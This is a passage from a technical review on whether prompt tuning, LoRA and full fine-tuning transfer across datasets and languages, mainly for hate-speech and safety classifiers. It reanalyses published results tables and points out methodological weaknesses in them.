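Prompt tuning and full fine-tuning score about the same on SQuAD, so differences in the other rows show how well each method transfers. The 12.5-point gain on TextbookQA is much larger than the spread between runs. Lester et al. report larger gains on domains further from SQuAD's, and DROP, which shares SQuAD's Wikipedia domain, shows no gain. DuoRC doesn't fit this pattern, because its film plots are a new domain but full fine-tuning still scored slightly higher. Prompt tuning leads by 2.0 points on average across the six datasets, but trails by 0.1 without TextbookQA. The differences on the other five datasets are small and go both ways. Lester et al. don't analyse the errors on TextbookQA, so we don't know what full fine-tuning got wrong there.

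The second task is closer to safety classification because it has a yes-or-no answer. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled as duplicates or not, and MRPC contains pairs of sentences from news articles, labeled as paraphrases or not. Lester and colleagues trained on each dataset and tested on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
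| QQP (363,849 pairs) | MRPC | Full fine-tuning | 73.1 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 2.1 |
| | | Prompt tuning | 76.3 ± 0.1 | 84.3 ± 0.3 |
| MRPC (3,668 pairs) | QQP | Full fine-tuning | 74.9 ± 1.3 | 70.9 ± 1.2 |
| | | Prompt tuning | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 69.7 ± 0.3 |

Prompt tuning was better by about three points after training on QQP. After training on MRPC, which is about a hundredth the size of QQP, prompt tuning had slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower F1.

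Even the three-point gain is hard to interpret, because 37% of pairs in QQP's training set are positive, compared with 67% in MRPC's. A model trained on QQP may therefore label too few MRPC pairs as paraphrases, and prompt tuning may have scored higher partly because its outputs happened to suit the new threshold better. ROC-AUC would help settle this, but Lester and colleagues report only accuracy and F1. In MRPC's validation set, 68.4% of pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" would get an F1 of 81.2, the same as full fine-tuning.

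The two methods may also have started from different models. In their main experiments, Lester et al. fully fine-tuned the public T5 1.1 models, but they trained soft prompts on versions that had been trained for an extra 100,000 steps to continue ordinary text. If they did the same in the transfer tests, the extra training could account for some of the gains.

### How full fine-tuning can distort a model's features

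*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical argument for freezing. It compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the whole network and trains only a new final layer on its features (the numbers the network calculates from each input). The paper proves its main result for a model with two linear layers, and a small example shows the mechanism.

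Suppose a comment's true hostility is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the strength of its insults and x₂ is the strength of its threats. Pretraining has given the model one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature equals the true hostility. The final layer multiplies this feature by a weight v, which starts at 0. The training comments contain insults but no threats, so x₂ is 0 for all of them.

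Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 1. The model then scores both insults and threats correctly, although the training data contained no threats.

Full fine-tuning also trains b₁ and b₂. The gradient for b₂ is a multiple of x₂, which is always zero in training, so b₂ stays at 1. Meanwhile v and b₁ rise together until v × b₁ = 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model again scores insults perfectly, but it gives a threat of strength 1 a score of only 0.79. Training changed the feature's response to insults but not to threats, and the final layer now fits only the changed response. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. In their linear setting, as the pretrained features approach perfection, linear probing's error on unfamiliar data becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning.

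Kumar et al. then tested the prediction on images. Full fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 85.1% on data like the training data, compared with 82.9% for linear probing, but only 59.3% across ten shifted test sets, where linear probing averaged 66.2%. Linear probing did better on eight of the ten, and the two exceptions were sets whose makers had tried to replicate the original data closely. When they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object, full fine-tuning got 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. Stopping training early didn't solve the problem. Even when they used the shifted data to choose when to stop, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

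This fits the TextbookQA result but may not explain it. Much of the distortion arises because the new final layer starts out far from a good solution. When Kumar and colleagues trained that layer first and then fine-tuned everything, accuracy on the shifted sets rose to 68.9%, higher than with either method alone. T5 answers through its pretrained output layer, so full fine-tuning should distort it less than it distorts a BERT classifier with a new final layer.

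Second, unlike a linear probe, a soft prompt changes the features of both familiar and unfamiliar texts, even though the model's weights stay the same. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the related method of adding vectors at every layer, reports clear gains when models had to extrapolate beyond their training data. Adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model, also brought gains. According to the paper, the reason is an open question.

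The theory also assumes that the pretrained features are good. With features from a weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing even on shifted data. Freezing a small or older language model may therefore protect very little against shift.

### What a soft prompt cannot change

Freezing also limits what a classifier can learn. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, locate the limit in attention, the step at which a model decides how much each position in a text draws on every other position. Let A_ij be the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The shares for each i add up to 1. If a prefix takes up a share a_i, the rest of the text gets

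A′_ij = A_ij · (1 − a_i)

Suppose a word gives 0.6 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to "stupid". If the prefix takes half of its attention, these shares drop to 0.3 and 0.1, but "not" still gets three times as much as "stupid". No prefix can change that ratio within the layer. For a prefix of one vector, the output at position i becomes

t′_i = a_i · c + (1 − a_i) · t_i

where t_i is the output without the prefix and c is a vector that depends only on the prefix. The prefix pushes every output in the same direction, and the text affects only how hard it pushes. Full fine-tuning can change both the ratios and the outputs in any way.

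Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers. They pretrained one to sort numbers in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy, and then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and prefix tuning 0%. They pretrained another on four tasks (sorting in either order, adding one and adding two) without indicating which task to do. With a prefix to select the task, it reached at least 90% accuracy on each. A prefix could also combine two of the tasks, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But prefix tuning reached only 1% on a new task that involved counting how often each number occurred. LoRA reached 92% on the counting task with exactly as many trained parameters as a prefix that got 0%, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters.

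*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a more general argument. It treats a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor, which assigns probabilities to the tasks it might face and updates them on the input. A prompt, including a soft one, acts as evidence, which can make an already possible task much more likely but can't raise a task's probability from zero. Genewein and colleagues conclude that some limits of prompting can only be overcome by changing the weights.

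It is less clear how much this matters in large models. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly used toy problems, and they show that a prefix in one layer can change the attention ratios in the next, though less flexibly than full fine-tuning can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefix tuning significantly changed attention patterns in large language models but still performed badly, and it looks for another cause of the poor performance. The two papers are compatible because the limit on ratios applies within a single layer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* also predicts that a prefix will have less influence when the input is long. If so, ten vectors will have less effect on a long conversation than on a short comment.

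*On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) gives a more encouraging result for a one-layer model in which each token is either relevant or irrelevant to the label. It proves that training can find a prompt that attends to the relevant tokens. However, the proof uses a simplified form of attention designed to isolate the prompt's role.

The limits also depend on the type of model. Petrov and colleagues treat a soft prompt as a special case of a prefix, and this works for PaLM and GPT-2, where each position attends only to earlier ones. The soft prompt comes first, so the text can't affect what the model computes at the prompt's positions. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the equivalence fails in bidirectional encoders with two or more layers, such as T5's. From the second layer on, the soft prompt's positions carry information from the text,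 and the text's positions can attend to it. The soft prompt's push then no longer has a fixed direction, so a soft prompt may be able to do more in T5 than the theory suggests.

How well a prompt-tuned safety classifier adapts to a new rule depends on whether the model already has the concepts that the rule requires. A ban on hostile comments requires a concept that any large language model has learned in pretraining. A ban on insults that exempts insults to politicians combines two familiar concepts, much as the sorting model combined sorting with adding one. A code word that a hostile community invented after the model's pretraining is harder. Tuning a soft prompt might teach the model to react to the word wherever it appears, but getting the model to read the word as the name of an ethnic group and tell attacks from harmless uses would probably be difficult. LoRA and full fine-tuning can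 in principle teach a new meaning, but 80 examples may be too few for those methods too.

### Would the benefit carry over to small safety datasets?

Lester and colleagues' clearest gains came from training sets of 87,599 and 363,849 examples. The smaller of these, SQuAD, is about a thousand times the size of an 80-example safety dataset. Full fine-tuning easily overfits small datasets, so freezing might help more with less data, but a soft prompt can also overfit. With 80 labels, PaLM's ten-vector soft prompt has about a thousand trained values per label. The paper's only test with a smaller training set used 3,668 MRPC pairs, and prompt tuning had no clear advantage there.

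In question answering, it is mainly the input distribution, P(x), that shifts between domains, because an answer about a biology textbook is correct for much the same reason as one about a Wikipedia article. Between safety datasets, the labelling rule often changes too, and knowledge of language doesn't help with that.

A soft prompt can also rely on a misleading cue that the frozen model already recognises, such as the small talk in the ParlAI datasets. Suppose a model has one feature that is 1 for offensive messages and 0 otherwise, and another that is 0 for small talk and 1 otherwise. If all the harmless training messages are small talk and none of the offensive ones are, the two features agree on every training example, and a classifier can use either one, or an even mix, without error. A polite post about taxes then scores 0 on the first feature and 1 on the second. The even mix gives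 it 0.5, right at the usual threshold, and a classifier that uses only the second feature gives it 1. Freezing the model preserves both features, but it doesn't make training more likely to favour the first.

Petrov and colleagues' equations suggest how a soft prompt could learn a cue as narrow as a single word. The share of attention that goes to the prompt, a_i, depends on the word at position i, so training could find a prompt vector that attracts attention from the word "gay" and pushes the output towards "yes". We don't know how often this happens. When Petrov et al. examined trained prefixes, the attention on each prefix position was nearly the same whatever the input.

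### Later comparisons

The 2021 experiments are still influential. *From Weights to Activations*, an April 2026 review of ways to adapt language models by Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, gives soft prompts a plus for generalisation, which it defines as meaning that the literature commonly demonstrates it. For this rating, they cite only the paper by Lester and colleagues. They could have drawn on a broader comparison, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), which adapted models to SQuAD with full fine-tuning, adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA, then tested them on other datasets. The review also gives full fine-tuning and LoRA a plus for generalisation, so its ratings are no reason to prefer prompt tuning.

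*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) uses safety data to test a related idea, that small changes to a model protect it better than large ones. It compares LoRA with full fine-tuning but does not include prompt tuning. The researchers, most of them at Fiddler AI, trained 400-million-parameter models on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, each labelled safe or unsafe, and tested the models on three other collections: WildJailbreak (synthetic prompts, many written to get round safety rules), ToxicChat (real user prompts) and OR-Bench (mainly harmless prompts that look harmful).

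Every column of the table except the last gives balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the recall on unsafe prompts and the recall on safe prompts. In the last column, lower is better. The encoder attends to words in both directions, while the decoder attends only to earlier words. Ministral 3 8B is a larger model that was given written instructions but no training on the task.

| Model | Method | Aegis 2.0 (source) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
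|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9% |
| Encoder | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1% |
| Decoder | LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7% |
| Decoder | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3% |
| Decoder, label and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1% |
| Decoder, label and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Instructions only | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6% |

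LoRA gave no general protection against shift. Among the models trained on labels alone, it did worse than full fine-tuning on every shifted dataset. When the decoder also had to write a one-sentence reason after each label, the results were mixed. Some of LoRA's deficit may come from a poor learning rate. When Alderete and colleagues later tuned the learning rate for each method on the encoder, the gap on Aegis 2.0 disappeared, with LoRA scoring 84.4 and full fine-tuning 84.1. The table's scores on shifted data come from the original rates.

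These results don't refute Lester and colleagues, because LoRA changes how the model processes text. Earlier work that Alderete et al. cite found that LoRA's additions to the weights can cause forgetting. The frozen models were also small, so they had less general knowledge to protect.

Ministral, used without further training, had the lowest score on Aegis 2.0, but it did better than all the trained models on WildJailbreak and flagged far fewer harmless prompts on OR-Bench. Training on a single dataset could explain these results by making a classifier narrower, but Ministral is also about twenty times larger and may have seen the test data in pretraining. A fairer test would train a soft prompt for Ministral on the same 29,095 prompts and check whether it still flagged so few harmless ones.

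## What happens when a prompt trained on one dataset is tested on another?

Lester et al. tested transfer on questions and paraphrases. In 2023, He et al. ran the same kind of test on toxic text. They trained a soft prompt for T5-base (220 million parameters) on each of five datasets, then used each prompt to classify test items from the other four without further training. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on a larger model.

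### The five datasets

| Dataset | Source of the texts | Counted as toxic | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab | Posts labelled hateful or offensive | 3,050 |
| USElectionHate20 | Tweets with election hashtags or politicians' names | Tweets labelled hateful or offensive | 118 |
| HateCheck | Sentences written to test hate speech classifiers | Sentences that most annotators labelled hateful | 484 |
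| SBIC | Reddit, Twitter and fringe sites such as Gab and Stormfront | Posts labelled offensive | 11,000 |
| MHS | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | Comments with a hate speech score above 0 | 5,762 |

SBIC stands for Social Bias Inference Corpus and MHS for Measuring Hate Speech. The five rules overlap but differ. An insult to a senator can count as toxic in USElectionHate20, but HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse of particular groups, so the same insult would count as harmless there. He and colleagues acknowledge that definitions vary and treat this as a reason to use prompt tuning, because each soft prompt learns its own dataset's definition from the examples. A prompt tested on another dataset still applies the definition it learned in training.

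He and colleagues balanced every dataset, so the share of harmful texts is the same in every source and target. Apart from chance, any loss in performance must therefore come from a change in the texts or in the labelling rule.

### F1 on the other datasets

Each row of the table is one soft prompt, and each column is a test set. Scores in italics are for prompts tested on the dataset they were trained on.

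| Trained on | HateXplain | USElectionHate20 | HateCheck | SBIC | MHS | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | *0.731* | 0.488 | 0.373 | 0.419 | 0.688 | 0.492 |
| USElectionHate20 | 0.650 | *0.833* | 0.472 | 0.485 | 0.733 | 0.585 |
| HateCheck | 0.543 | 0.297 | *0.841* | 0.534 | 0.579 | 0.488 |
| SBIC | 0.638 | 0.404 | 0.646 | *0.844* | 0.655 | 0.586 |
| MHS | 0.694 | 0.581 | 0.610 | 0.518 | *0.775* | 0.601 |
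| Perspective API | 0.703 | 0.506 | 0.784 | 0.669 | 0.790 | – |

Mean F1 falls from 0.81 when a prompt is tested on the dataset it was trained on to 0.55 when it is tested on another. Perspective API, which as far as is publicly known was not trained on any of the five datasets, averages 0.69. A transferred prompt beats it in one of 20 cases, when the MHS prompt classifies election tweets.

A classifier that flagged every item would have an F1 of 0.667 on balanced data. Only three of the 20 transfer scores are higher (0.688, 0.694 and 0.733), and MHS is either the source or the target dataset in all three.

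The loss from using a prompt trained on another dataset ranges from 0.04 to 0.54. The MHS prompt scores 0.04 lower on HateXplain than HateXplain's own prompt, and the election prompt scores 0.04 lower on MHS than MHS's own prompt. The HateCheck prompt scores 0.54 lower on the election tweets than their own prompt. The size of the loss depends partly on how well the target dataset's own prompt scored. MHS's own prompt reached only 0.775 on MHS, which left less room for a transferred prompt to score below it. Near-copies of test sentences in HateCheck's training set may have inflated its own prompt's score of 0.841, which would make the losses on HateCheck look larger than they are.

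### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold?

The comparison with flagging everything makes the transferred prompts look worse than they are. On balanced data, a classifier's F1 rises as it flags more items, even if it picks them at random. Random flagging gives an F1 of 0.29 if the classifier flags a fifth of the items, 0.50 if it flags half and 0.667 if it flags them all.

Accuracy doesn't have this problem here, since all three random classifiers would score 50%. He and colleagues report accuracy in an appendix, and all 20 transferred prompts score above 50%. They average 59.5%, compared with 79.4% for prompts tested on their own datasets, so they keep about a third of the advantage over guessing. Three of the 20 results could easily be due to chance, given the size of the test sets. These are the HateCheck prompt on HateXplain (50.7%) and on the election tweets (55.9%), and the SBIC prompt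 on the election tweets (55.1%).

The appendix also gives recall. Because the test sets are balanced, recall and accuracy together determine the false-positive rate. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the percentage of toxic items that the prompt flagged, and the second is the percentage of harmless items that it flagged.

| Trained on | HateXplain | USElectionHate20 | HateCheck | SBIC | MHS |
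|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | – | 36 / 10 | 26 / 15 | 30 / 15 | 65 / 25 |
| USElectionHate20 | 69 / 43 | – | 38 / 23 | 42 / 32 | 80 / 39 |
| HateCheck | 59 / 57 | 19 / 7 | – | 46 / 25 | 62 / 51 |
| SBIC | 79 / 68 | 31 / 20 | 82 / 71 | – | 78 / 61 |
| MHS | 79 / 48 | 46 / 12 | 62 / 41 | 45 / 28 | – |

On HateCheck, the SBIC prompt has a much higher F1 than the HateXplain prompt (0.646 vs. 0.373), but their accuracies are nearly identical, at 55.2% and 55.6%. The F1 scores differ because the SBIC prompt flags about three quarters of all the sentences, while the HateXplain prompt flags about a fifth. Neither prompt is much good at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones at the threshold it uses.

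A different threshold might improve a prompt's results on a new dataset. Suppose a prompt gives every toxic post on a new forum a score between 0.30 and 0.45 and every harmless post a score below 0.25. The ranking is perfect, with a ROC-AUC of 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the prompt flags nothing and its F1 is 0. Moving the threshold to 0.28 would raise the F1 to 1. If the toxic and harmless posts have the same distribution of scores, no threshold will separate them.

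We can't tell from the published figures which of these is closer to the truth. Recall and the false-positive rate fix only one point on a classifier's ROC curve. On HateCheck, the HateXplain prompt has a recall of 26% and a false-positive rate of 15%, which are compatible with any ROC-AUC from 0.22 to 0.89. The ROC-AUC and the F1 at the best threshold for the target dataset would settle the question if they were reported for each of the 20 pairs.

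He and colleagues also calculated Perspective API's F1 at adjusted thresholds, which made a large difference on two of the five datasets. On the election tweets, F1 rises from 0.506 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.762 at 0.23, and on SBIC it rises from 0.669 to 0.782. It hardly changes on the other three. The one case where a transferred prompt beats Perspective therefore depends on using a poorly chosen threshold for Perspective.

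The transferred prompts may have a similar problem on the election tweets. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 36% of the toxic tweets and wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. The four transferred prompts caught between 19% and 46% and wrongly flagged between 7% and 20%. All five classifiers flagged too few tweets in this dataset, and a lower threshold would probably have raised their F1. The SBIC prompt has the opposite problem on HateXplain, HateCheck and MHS, where it flags more than 60% of the harmless items. False alarms are unsurprising on HateCheck, because many of its harmless sentences deliberately resemble hateful ones, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it, but HateXplain and MHS are collections of ordinary posts.

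These false alarms would matter more on a live forum than the F1 scores indicate. The MHS prompt has the highest F1 of any transferred prompt on HateXplain, but if it kept the same two rates on a forum where one post in a hundred is toxic, it would send moderators about 60 harmless posts for every toxic one.

### Do prompts from broad datasets transfer better?

He et al. report that the MHS prompt transfers best, and they attribute this to the variety of MHS, which includes insults, humiliation, violence and hate speech. They suspect the HateXplain prompt transfers badly because datasets like HateXplain have a relatively narrow definition of toxicity.

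The MHS prompt has the best record, with higher mean accuracy than each of the other four prompts on the targets that both had to classify. But its lead over the HateXplain prompt comes mostly from flagging more items. On the three targets they share, MHS leads by 0.57 to 0.43 in mean F1 but only by 62% to 59% in mean accuracy. The HateXplain prompt caught fewer toxic items and raised fewer false alarms.

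The explanation may be partly right, since a classifier trained on a narrow definition of toxicity could well flag fewer posts. But the definition used for HateXplain doesn't seem narrow, because the experiment counted both offensive and hateful posts as toxic.

The other datasets fit the explanation less well. SBIC covers more online communities than MHS and is about four times as large, but its prompt averages only 56% accuracy on the other datasets. On the targets SBIC shares with HateXplain, SBIC's prompt gets 56% and HateXplain's gets 63%. USElectionHate20 contains only a few hundred tweets about a single election, yet its prompt has nearly the same mean F1 as MHS's and the same mean accuracy as HateXplain's.

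MHS may transfer well for reasons other than breadth. It contains Twitter posts, as do three of the other four datasets. Unlike the other datasets' labels, its labels combine annotators' answers to several questions into one continuous score, which may make them less dependent on one group's idea of what "offensive" means. Isolating the effect of breadth would require training sets of equal size from one platform, labelled by the same people, that differ only in how many kinds of harm they contain.

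Evidence from other types of classifier favours varied training data. *HateBench* (2025) tests hate speech detectors on text written by language models and also compares them on existing datasets. Detectors trained on several datasets, or with people adding examples during training, generally did better on unfamiliar data, while a BERT model trained on HateXplain did especially well on that dataset. The detectors also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

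### Other differences between the five prompts

The training sets range from 586 to 93,346 items, but He and colleagues trained every prompt for 2,000 steps of 32 items, or 64,000 items in total. The election prompt was therefore trained on each of its tweets about 109 times and the MHS prompt on each comment about three times, while the SBIC prompt did not get through its training set once. A prompt could do badly elsewhere because its dataset is narrow, because it trained too long on too few texts, or because it trained too briefly on many, and these factors vary together in this experiment.

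The table also can't show how a small training set affects transfer. Only one of its prompts, the election prompt, was trained on fewer than a thousand examples, and it transferred better than two of the prompts trained on more. That is mildly encouraging for small datasets, but it is one prompt, and differences in platform and labelling rule could hide a large effect of size. The prompts trained on 500 examples could have shown the effect of size with the source held constant, but the paper reports only their scores on their own datasets.

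The experiment also doesn't test whether freezing the model helps, since it includes no T5-base model fully fine-tuned on the same five datasets. The nearest comparison is ToxicBERT, a BERT model trained on a separate toxicity corpus. It averaged 65% accuracy on the five datasets and did better on each of them than the average transferred prompt. Because its training data also differed, we can't draw a definite conclusion about prompt tuning as a method from these results.

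The results come from one small model, with a single score for each pair of datasets. Scores in the same paper varied widely between models even without a change of dataset, so another run or another model could easily change which source dataset looks best. The evidence for an overall drop is stronger, because every transferred prompt scored lower than the prompt trained on the target dataset.

### A case where transfer worked

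He and colleagues also used learned prompts to rewrite toxic sentences politely, and a prompt trained on another dataset reduced toxicity more than one trained on the target dataset. They trained a prompt for T5-base on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences paired with polite versions, and tested it on a similar dataset called Parallel. Perspective API, which scores toxicity from 0 to 1, gave the original sentences an average of 0.755. The average fell to 0.408 after rewriting with the prompt trained on Parallel and to 0.251 with the one trained on ParaDetox.

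ParaDetox has about ten times as many training pairs, which He and colleagues suggest as the explanation. The task is also the same in both datasets, and Perspective scored the results, so the prompt didn't have to match the judgement of a new group of annotators, as it did in the classification experiment. The comparison is incomplete because a prompt can lower toxicity by deleting most of a sentence, and the paper doesn't report how well the transferred prompt preserved meaning. The experiment also used prefix tuning rather than the input-only method.

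### Misspelled insults

People who want to avoid a filter often disguise words. He et al. took 100 toxic posts from HateCheck, some of which already contained spellings such as "tr4sh" and "crippl3", and classified them with T5-small, using a soft prompt trained on HateCheck. Accuracy was 98%. When they disguised the toxic words further, by repeating a letter several times or putting spaces between the letters, accuracy fell to 97%. They conclude that prompt tuning is robust to adversarial perturbation.

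That conclusion is too broad because all 100 posts were toxic. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100% both times, and this one flags about a quarter of the harmless sentences in HateCheck's test set. Harmless posts would also have to be altered to show whether odd spelling simply makes the classifier more likely to flag any post.

The test also changes the appearance of only a word or two in each post, while the source, topics and annotation rule stay the same. The training data already contained misspellings, and the meaning of HateCheck's template sentences is often clear without the disguised word. The test is therefore unlike moving to a forum with its own slang and standards for what is acceptable.

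In two other tests in the same paper, disguised spellings did seem to cause errors. One task was to mark the toxic words within a post. When the posts were disguised in the same way, the model marked the same words as before in 57 of 100 posts and missed some or all of them in 38. He and colleagues attributed this to a lack of disguised words in that training set, which suggests that the good result on HateCheck depended on having such words in the training data. They also examined the 20 election tweets that T5-base got wrong and attributed two of the errors to variant spellings such as "F@&CK".

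### Newer tests

The closest successor is *Fine-Grained Transfer Learning for Harmful Content Detection through Label-Specific Soft Prompt Tuning* (Ghorbanpour, Hangya and Fraser, 2025), which also used soft prompts and T5 but tuned every prompt from another dataset again on the target dataset. Its results therefore show whether such a prompt is a good starting point for tuning. The paper reports them in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

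With the standard method of training one soft prompt per task, T5-base averaged 57.1 over ten English and German tasks when the prompt started from random words and 60.0 when it started from a prompt trained on another dataset. Ghorbanpour and colleagues then gave each label its own soft prompt. Starting each one from the label's name gave 61.3, and starting from the average of other datasets' prompts for the same type of label gave 62.0. Starting from the average of all the other datasets' prompts, regardless of label, gave 59.0, which is worse than using the label's name. So when plenty of target data is available, starting from other datasets' prompts for "hate" helps only slightly more than starting from the word "hate".

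They also plotted the trained prompts and found that prompts for similar labels lie close together. Some of this closeness may predate training, because the prompts for each label started from the embedding of the label's name. The plot is therefore uncertain evidence that different datasets teach a common concept of hate.

Their one-shot experiment comes closest to using borrowed prompts without retraining. In it, a more elaborate version of the method, which learns how to mix the borrowed prompts, scored between 41 and 49 on the three two-class tasks, about the same as random guessing. With all the training data, it scored between 71 and 87. The part that mixes the prompts was almost untrained in the one-shot setting, so the low one-shot scores may understate what the borrowed prompts contain.

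LoRA-tuned classifiers have had more cross-dataset tests, and one study reports almost no loss in performance. In *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small classifiers on the internal features of LLaMA and Vicuna, two 7-billion-parameter models. In some cases they first tuned the models with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. For each of nine datasets, the best classifier trained on a different dataset reached an F1 of at least 0.95. For example, a classifier trained on Gab posts scored 0.952 on Reddit.

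These scores are hard to accept as evidence of transfer because the tuned models had already seen 1,000 examples from each of the nine datasets, including the target. The test labels may also have leaked into the features, which would be a worse problem. Nasir and colleagues describe converting each text into a format with three fields (the instruction, the text and the output) before extracting the features, and the output is the label, "hateful" or "neutral". If they filled in that field for the test items too, the classifier could get the answer from its input. The paper doesn't rule this out, and such a leak would explain why scores are close to perfect both within and across datasets whose annotators used different definitions.

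More recent work also finds that performance drops on new datasets. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA-tuned classifiers with a checklist. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group, and a small decision tree turns the answers into a verdict. The tuned classifiers did better on their own datasets, but the checklist lost less when the dataset changed. Girón and colleagues claim that the checklist matched or beat the tuned classifiers on new datasets for several combinations of model and training set, but not all. The checklist gets its robustness from questions that people wrote, and only the decision tree learns from the dataset's labels.

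*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) is relevant to two of the weaknesses in the T5 experiment. Larger models did better across datasets, so T5-base probably makes transfer look worse than it would be with a current model. The choice of source dataset also mattered, and the Implicit Hate Corpus appeared to be the best. The paper also compares fine-tuning NV-Embed, a large text-embedding model, with freezing it and training only a final layer. Freezing lowered performance by less than 2 percentage points on the source dataset but by up to 7 on others. This is the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues found with images, and another reason not to assume that a frozen model is safer under distribution shift.

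The most encouraging result comes from *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026), which used QLoRA to tune Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 36 English hate speech datasets and also ran tests with one dataset left out of tuning at a time. On AMI18, a set of tweets labelled for misogyny, the untuned model scored 59.8. Tuning on the other datasets raised the score to 78.4, and including AMI18 raised it to 81.0. Tuning on AMI18 alone gave 74.8, less than tuning on only the other datasets.

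This loss is much smaller than in the T5 experiment, but the conditions were easier. The remaining datasets include HatEval, which covers hate speech against women on Twitter, so neither the platform nor the kind of harm was new. Edman and colleagues also name the category in their question to the model, which gives it some information about the rule it has to apply, whereas the T5 prompts contained only the definition learned from their source dataset.

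## Do prompt-tuned classifiers carry over to other languages?

When Edman and colleagues left AMI18 out of training, the training and test tweets were still all in English. A new language is a bigger change, because the new text may share no words with the training examples. Mozes and colleagues expected that prompt-tuning a model pretrained on one language would produce a poor classifier for another. They didn't test this, and all their datasets are in English.

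That expectation applies to models that never learned the second language. Most large models now learn many languages in pretraining, so the result is less obvious for them. A soft prompt that brings out the concept of hostility in English might also do so in Turkish. Researchers have tested prompt tuning across languages on general tasks, and full fine-tuning and LoRA across languages on hate speech, but hardly anyone has tested prompt tuning across languages on hate speech.

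### Training in English, testing in other languages

Tu, Xiong and Zhou (*Prompt-Tuning Can Be Much Better Than Fine-Tuning on Cross-lingual Understanding*, 2022) froze XLM-R large, a 560-million-parameter encoder, and trained 16 or 32 vectors at each layer on English data. Park, Park and colleagues (*On the Analysis of Cross-Lingual Prompt Tuning for Decoder-based Multilingual Model*, 2023) did much the same with XGLM-564M, a decoder pretrained on 30 languages. Both teams compared the result with full fine-tuning on the same English data.

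The table shows accuracy on XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The XLM-R figures for single languages are means of the five runs in the paper's appendix, and the XGLM figures are means of three runs.

| Test language | XLM-R, full | XLM-R, prompt | XGLM, full | XGLM, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (source) | 88.2 | 88.8 | 81.9 | 82.2 |
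| German | 82.0 | 82.1 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Spanish | 83.4 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| Russian | 78.6 | 80.6 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| Chinese | 78.2 | 78.4 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| Turkish | 77.8 | 79.3 | 64.5 | 69.2 |
| Arabic | 77.4 | 78.6 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Thai | 76.0 | 77.7 | 59.4 | 67.5 |
| Urdu | 71.0 | 72.5 | 56.9 | 62.8 |
| Swahili | 70.2 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 64.9 |
| Mean of all 15 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

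Prompt tuning did at least as well in every language, but the average gain for XLM-R was only about one point, less than the paper's title suggests. Gains on the other tasks were similar: 0.5 points on PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases), 1.0 on part-of-speech tagging, and 1.7 and 1.4 on two question-answering datasets. Both methods still score about ten points lower on XNLI in other languages than in English.

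Tu and colleagues also report that prompt tuning narrows the gap between English and the other languages on PAWS-X from 12.4 points to 8.7, but the 12.4 may come from an older baseline rather than their own runs. In the scores by language in their appendix, with a few misprints corrected against the row averages, the gap narrows only from about 9 points to 8.5. Most of the benefit on PAWS-X is therefore a small improvement in all languages, including English.

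XGLM gained more on XNLI, and Park and colleagues conclude that prompt tuning helps most in languages with little pretraining text. They suggest that the tokenizer cuts words in these languages into small pieces, which then act a little like a written prompt. That explanation is speculative, and the gains only loosely track the amount of pretraining text. Russian has the second-largest share of that text among the languages tested, yet it gained almost as much as Swahili, which has the smallest. Unstable fine-tuning also explains some of the difference. The three fully fine-tuned models had a standard deviation of 5.4 points on Thai, compared with 1.0 for the prompt-tuned ones.

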